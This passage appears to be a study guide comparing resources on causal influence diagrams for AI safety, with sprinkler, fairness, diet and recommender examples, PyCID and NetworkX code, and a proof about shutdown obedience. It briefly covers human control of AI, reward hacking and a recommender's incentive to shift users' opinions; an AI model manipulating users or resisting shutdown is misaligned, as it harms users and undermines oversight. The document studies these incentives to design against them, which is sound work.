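| Carey, Fox and Everitt | Probability, d-separation, potential responses | Causal graphs, fairness, influence, human control, agents, games, generalisation | Basic definitions | None in the slides |
| Forum sequence | Conditional probability | Causal models, agency, incentives, reward hacking | Colliders and d-separation | None in the posts on causality and incentives |
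| Levine | University mathematics | Bayesian networks, interventions, CIDs, world models | Counterfactuals and incentives | Open research problems |
| Forney and Mueller | Basic probability | Associations, interventions, counterfactuals | Decision and utility nodes | Yes, including coding |

### The UAI tutorial

Carey, Fox and Everitt's tutorial starts with a causal graph of a lawn, in which rain affects whether a sprinkler is on, and both affect whether the grass is green. The graph has three factors: P(rain), P(sprinkler | rain) and P(green | rain, sprinkler). The tutorial then presents the same graph as an influence diagram, in which the sprinkler is a decision. The agent now chooses P(sprinkler | rain), and the other two factors stay the same. The example quickly shows that a policy is a factor that the model leaves unspecified and the agent chooses.

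The next topic is fairness, and the example is a program that screens job applications. Gender affects which degree applicants have, the program receives the degree as an input, and its utility depends on how closely its prediction matches a human assessor's judgement. Carey, Fox and Everitt distinguish between auditing a finished program and auditing the procedure that trains it. An auditor can calculate whether a finished program meets a chosen definition of fairness. Before training there is no program to check, so the auditor asks whether every optimal program would be unfair.

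Control incentives come after fairness. This is a helpful order, because readers practise ordinary counterfactuals before they meet nested ones.

The slides use d-separation and potential responses without defining either, so they suit someone who has already read the relevant parts of the *Primer*. Class Central's *UAI 2023 Tutorial* page lists the video as 1 hour 36 minutes long, which is little time for so many topics.

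Although the slides set no exercises, the part on human control contains a result that readers can prove for themselves. H is a person's command, S is the state of the system and U is the utility of the outcome. H = 0 is a command to shut down, and S = 0 means that the system has shut down. The result assumes three conditions:

- Obedience: S_(H=0) = 0. The system shuts down if the person tells it to.
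- Vigilance: if E[U | pa^H] < E[U_(S=0) | pa^H], then H = 0. The person commands a shutdown whenever, given what they can see (pa^H), shutting down would be better on average.
- Caution: E[U_(S=0)] ≥ 0. Shutting down does no harm on average.

Together, these conditions imply that E[U] ≥ 0, which is the tutorial's definition of safety. The proof is by contradiction. Assume that in some situation the person can recognise, shutting down would be better on average than what actually happens. By vigilance, the person commands a shutdown, and by obedience, the system shuts down. The actual outcome is then the shutdown itself, which contradicts the assumption. So in every situation the person can recognise, the actual outcome is at least as good on average as shutting down. Averaging over these situations gives E[U] ≥ E[U_(S=0)], and by caution E[U_(S=0)] ≥ 0.

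The proof takes a few lines, but its assumption of vigilance is demanding. The assumption uses true expectations, so a person who sees a reassuring report must correctly allow for how often such reports are false. Carey, Fox and Everitt also mention a version that doesn't need a vigilant human but requires the system itself to shut down at the right times. They consider this version less robust.

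### The forum sequence

In the first post, *Introduction to Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues promise to keep jargon to a minimum so that researchers from many backgrounds can follow. The other posts cover causality, agency, incentives and reward hacking. The sequence's description also lists generalisation, fairness and corrigibility (an AI system's willingness to accept correction), but none of these has its own post. The tutorial covers all three, so it complements the sequence well.

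The second post, *Causality: A Brief Introduction* by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, assumes only basic conditional probability but covers a lot in a short space. It distinguishes nine kinds of model, because a model can have no agents, one or several, and can answer questions about correlations, interventions or counterfactuals.

The post uses a sprinkler example throughout but changes the numbers, and working out how they change is a good exercise. In the first model, the sprinkler is on 30 per cent of the time. The grass is always green when the sprinkler is on, and is green 30 per cent of the time when it is off. The second model adds rain, which falls 30 per cent of the time. The sprinkler is on whenever it isn't raining, and the grass is green if it rains or the sprinkler is on.

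| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler on | 30% | 70% |
| Grass green, seeing the sprinkler off | 30% | 100% |
| Grass green, turning the sprinkler off | 30% | 30% |
| Grass green, turning the sprinkler on | 100% | 100% |

The two models predict the same result when somebody switches the sprinkler on or off, but they make different predictions about what an observer would see if nobody interfered. In the second model, rain is a common cause of the sprinkler's state and the colour of the grass, so an unused sprinkler is evidence of rain. A reader who can fill in this table and explain the second row understands the difference between conditioning and intervening.

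Hammond and colleagues use the second model to compute a counterfactual. If the sprinkler was on and the grass was green, it can't have been raining, so without the sprinkler the grass would not have been green. They treat rain as background noise that affects both the sprinkler and the grass. *Agent Incentives* requires independent noise terms, so rain would need its own node in its framework.

Adding more agents to the example shows how information differs from influence. Mr Jones sometimes sows new grass, which makes him more likely to use the sprinkler. Birds that want to eat the seeds can't see them from a distance, but they can see the sprinkler. The birds therefore have a reason to watch the sprinkler, but they gain nothing from the watering itself, because the only directed path from the sprinkler to their food runs through their own decision about where to go.

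The main omission is d-separation. The post on causality doesn't mention it or colliders, and in the incentives post Everitt and colleagues give it a single sentence. That is enough to see why a weather forecast is useful to Mr Jones, but not why the gold coin became useful once the agent could also see the lamp, which depends on a path that opens only when the agent observes a collider. Anyone who wants to apply the test for value of information to a new diagram should first do the d-separation exercises in the *Primer*.

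One commenter asked how to choose the variables, a question the textbooks also mostly leave open. In the commenter's example, a sensor turns on a sprinkler when it detects a violet cube. A cube painted with a fine mixture of red and blue looks violet to a person but not to the sensor, so the sprinkler stays off and the grass dies. Someone replied that causal claims do depend on the choice of variables, and that the person and the sensor were measuring different things, but that ordinary language has the same problem. This is a reasonable defence of causal models, but an analyst still has to check that a node labelled "user's opinions" means the same thing in the diagram, the logs and the recommender.

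### Levine's survey for mathematicians

Levine organises AI safety by branch of mathematics, so that readers can turn to their own field. The section on probability and causality goes from Bayesian networks to CIDs in about four paragraphs. It gives the factorisation, describes d-separation in a sentence, and explains interventions with the example of a smoke machine, which makes smoke without making fire more likely. It then introduces decision and utility nodes in one sentence and turns almost immediately to the theorem about adaptable agents and causal models.

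To motivate the theorem, Levine imagines connecting a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets colder, the thermostat sends its signal for heat, which turns on the air conditioner and makes the room colder still. A system that kept working after changes like this would need to track what its output does.

A mathematician can follow this passage quickly but won't learn from it how to analyse the recommender. It doesn't introduce counterfactuals or the four incentive concepts, neither of which the theorem needs. It prepares readers better for research on world models than for *Agent Incentives*.

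Levine ends each section with at least one open problem instead of exercises. An open problem in the section on causality is to make the method for extracting an agent's causal model more realistic. In the umbrella example, an observer found the exact probability at which the agent began to take its umbrella. The existing proof assumes that the observer can learn the agent's policy exactly, including the probabilities of any random choices. Levine asks how many experiments the observer would need if each one showed only a single action, and suggests starting with a diagram of two variables, where one can calculate every causal model that fits the agent's behaviour.

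### Lessons for AI classes

Forney and Mueller wrote in 2022 that most AI curricula left out causality. They blamed the newness of the work, the different interests of statisticians and computer scientists, and a shortage of ready-made lessons. They added that even undergraduate causality textbooks had no direct examples from AI, citing the *Primer*. Their own lessons follow the *Primer*'s progression from associations to interventions and counterfactuals, but use examples about automated systems.

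One of these is DietBot, an app that recommends one of two diets. Its designers have run an experiment in one population and want to use the app in another, where people are younger. The diets work equally well for people of a given age in both places:

| | Healthy with diet A | Healthy with diet B | Share of first population | Share of second population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 30% | 40% | 20% | 90% |
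| 65 or over | 70% | 60% | 80% | 10% |

In the first population, diet A is better, because 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62 of people are healthy with it, compared with 0.56 for diet B. In the second, diet B is better, by 0.42 to 0.34. An app that kept the recommendation it learned in the first population would give most people in the second the wrong diet. The calculation reuses the experimental results for each age group and replaces only the age distribution. This is a simple example of how a causal model helps an agent adapt to a new environment.

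In another lesson, a medical assistant called MediBot gives patients whichever of two treatments they ask for. In a randomised trial, each treatment cured 70 per cent of patients. When patients choose, half ask for each treatment, but only 50 per cent of each group recover. Some unrecorded factor, such as which advertisements people saw, must influence both what they ask for and how they respond.

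Together, the two sets of results determine a counterfactual, namely how well patients would do with the treatment they did not ask for. Half of the trial patients who received treatment A would have asked for it, and 50 per cent of those recovered. Since 70 per cent of the whole group recovered, 90 per cent of the other half must have recovered (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7). Patients who ask for treatment B would therefore do much better with A. The same calculation shows that patients who ask for A would do better with B, so MediBot should find out which treatment each patient wants and prescribe the other one.

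Forney and Mueller don't draw MediBot as an influence diagram, but readers can do so by making the prescription a decision and recovery a utility. MediBot's best expected utility is 0.7 if it can't see what patients ask for and 0.9 if it can. The request therefore has a value of information of 0.2, even though it affects recovery only through the prescription. The request passes the graphical test because the unrecorded common cause leaves open a path from request to recovery.

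The lessons also include short programs that fit the same data with different sets of inputs, to show how adding or leaving out a variable changes the apparent effect of another. Forney and Mueller provide an online tool for practising with graphs, in which students see a probability distribution and have to connect the nodes.

Their experience of teaching these lessons may be as useful as the lessons themselves. One of their two sample courses, for high-school students, spends 15 weeks on roughly the contents of the *Primer*. The other, for undergraduates who already know some AI, combines causality with reinforcement learning. It originally started with causality, but students found it hard to appreciate the tools before they had a use for them. Later versions, which worked better, spent six weeks on reinforcement learning, then seven on causal inference and two on combining them.

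Forney and Mueller stress that their evidence is anecdotal, and it comes from people whose aims differ from those of most incentive analysts. Still, it suggests an easy experiment for anyone studying alone, which is to look at the recommender diagram and the questions researchers ask about it before starting the *Primer*.

On its website, the Causal Incentives Working Group recommends two online courses, AGI Safety Fundamentals and the ML Safety Course, as background on AI safety. For background on causality, it recommends only books. A student who follows this advice learns the two subjects separately and has to rely on the tutorial and the posts to connect them. The tutorial and posts provide some of the AI examples that Forney and Mueller found missing, but not the exercises.

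### PyCID

Some of the missing practice can come from PyCID, a free Python library for building and analysing influence diagrams (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, *PyCID*, 2021). It draws diagrams, finds optimal policies, calculates the effects of interventions and applies the graphical tests for all four incentive concepts to diagrams with one decision. It also finds equilibria in games with several agents. The Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* page links to four notebooks that run in a web browser and cover causal networks, CIDs, games and incentives.

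PyCID can calculate a variable's value of information and value of control. It does not quantify response incentives or instrumental control incentives, whose definitions need structural causal models. Fox and colleagues planned to add these calculations, but the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pycid* don't mention them.

Development appears to have stopped. According to Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software, the latest version, 0.8.2, came out on 19 September 2023, and the code had not changed since then as of the site's last check in 2025. An automated review in August 2025 scored the project 0 for maintenance because it found no activity in the previous 90 days. The developers haven't formally archived the project.

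PyCID may be difficult to install. It depends on a larger library, pgmpy, and in 2021 its developers had to restrict it to an old version of pgmpy because newer ones caused bugs. PyCID has had no release since 2023, while pgmpy reached version 1.1.2 in April 2026, according to pepy.tech's *pgmpy* page. A user's complaint about being unable to install PyCID was still open in a 2024 copy of Ecosyste.ms' list of PyCID issues. The library is best installed in a separate Python environment, where it can't interfere with other software.

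Some of the code in the 2021 paper also no longer works. Since version 0.7, a function's arguments must match the capitalisation of its parent nodes' names, so `lambda a, p` has to become `lambda A, P`. Version 0.8 replaced the commands for finding equilibria.

### An exercise with the recommender

Fox and colleagues include the diagram of the content recommender from *Agent Incentives*. O is the user's original opinions, M is the system's estimate of them, P is the choice of posts, I is the user's opinions after seeing the posts, and C is clicks. This code builds the diagram and applies the four tests:

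```python
import pycid

arrows = "M>P O>M O>I P>C P>I I>C"
edges = [tuple(a.split(">")) for a in arrows.split()]
diagram = pycid.CID(edges, decisions=["P"], utilities=["C"])

print(pycid.admits_voi_list(diagram, "P"))  # value of information
print(pycid.admits_ri_list(diagram, "P"))   # response incentive
print(pycid.admits_voc_list(diagram))       # value of control
print(pycid.admits_ici_list(diagram, "P"))  # instrumental control incentive
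```

Before running it, work out the four lists by hand. Then change the diagram so that the system earns reward for predicted clicks, PC, which depend only on the posts and the estimate M. To do this, replace the arrows I → C and P → C with M → PC and P → PC, and make PC the utility. The answers should be:

| | Reward for clicks | Reward for predicted clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | O, M | M |
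| Response incentive | O, M | O, M |
| Value of control | O, M, I, C | O, M, PC |
| Instrumental control incentive | P, I, C | P, PC |

If PyCID won't install, the test for instrumental control incentives takes only a few lines with NetworkX, a widely used library for working with graphs:

```python
import networkx as nx

arrows = "M>P O>M O>I P>C P>I I>C"
G = nx.DiGraph([tuple(a.split(">")) for a in arrows.split()])
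print([x for x in G
       if nx.has_path(G, "P", x) and nx.has_path(G, x, "C")])
```

The second half of the exercise adds numbers, using the simpler recommender from earlier sections. D is the choice of post, U is the click, and O now stands for whether the user's opinion has shifted.

```python
model = pycid.CID(
    [("D", "O"), ("D", "U"), ("O", "U")],
    decisions=["D"],
    utilities=["U"],
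)
model.add_cpds(
    D=[0, 1],
    O=lambda D: pycid.bernoulli(0.5 * D),
    U=lambda D, O: pycid.bernoulli(0.3 + 0.1 * D + 0.4 * O),
)
model.add_cpds(model.solve()["D"])

print(model.expected_utility(context={}, intervention={}))
print(model.expected_utility(context={}, intervention={"O": 0}))
print(model.expected_utility(context={}, intervention={"O": 1}))
```

Apart from rounding, the results should match the figures we calculated by hand, which were 0.6 for the optimal policy, 0.4 for unshifted opinions and 0.8 for a recommender that could shift everyone's opinion. PyCID can't compute nested counterfactuals, so this method gives the correct 0.4 only because neutral posts never shift opinions in this model.

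In the two columns of answers for the larger diagram, the user's original opinions lose their value of information when the reward is predicted clicks, because the prediction depends on them only through the estimate that the system already sees. They keep their response incentive, as the designers want, because the posts should still suit the user. The influenced opinions, I, no longer appear in any row, but the arrow from P to I remains, so the system still affects users' opinions as a side effect.
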